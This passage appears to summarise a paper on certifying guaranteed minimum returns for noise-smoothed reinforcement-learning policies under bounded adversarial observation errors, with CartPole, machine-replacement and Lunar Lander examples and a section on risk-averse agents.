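Adding more noise strengthens the guarantee but makes the policy's task harder. The paper uses a standard deviation of 0.2 for CartPole and 0.5 for machine replacement, and it computes minimum returns for total errors below 1 on all three tasks. Each minimum holds with 99% confidence because the paper estimates the return from a sample of runs. The minimums apply only to the policy with the added noise.

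The limit applies to the total error over a whole run, measured either as the sum of absolute errors or as the square root of the sum of squared errors. The proof assumes that the adversary puts all of the error into the first observation. The paper cites earlier work by Kumar and colleagues, who proved that any adversary with a limited total error can be converted into one of this kind, so the assumption may not restrict the result much. But a lasting fault reaches the limit quickly. A constant error of 0.01 in one quantity over 400 steps comes to 4 by the first measure and 0.2 by the second. In the Lunar Lander example, even 0.2 reduces the guaranteed return to zero.

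The paper also certified agents trained to avoid bad outcomes, even if that lowered their average return. Moderate risk aversion generally raised the guaranteed minimum, especially for larger errors, but too much lowered it again. In the machine-replacement problem, the cautious agents repaired the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong wear reading was less likely to change their decision. A cart that brakes at 16 m instead of 12 m tolerates errors for a similar reason.
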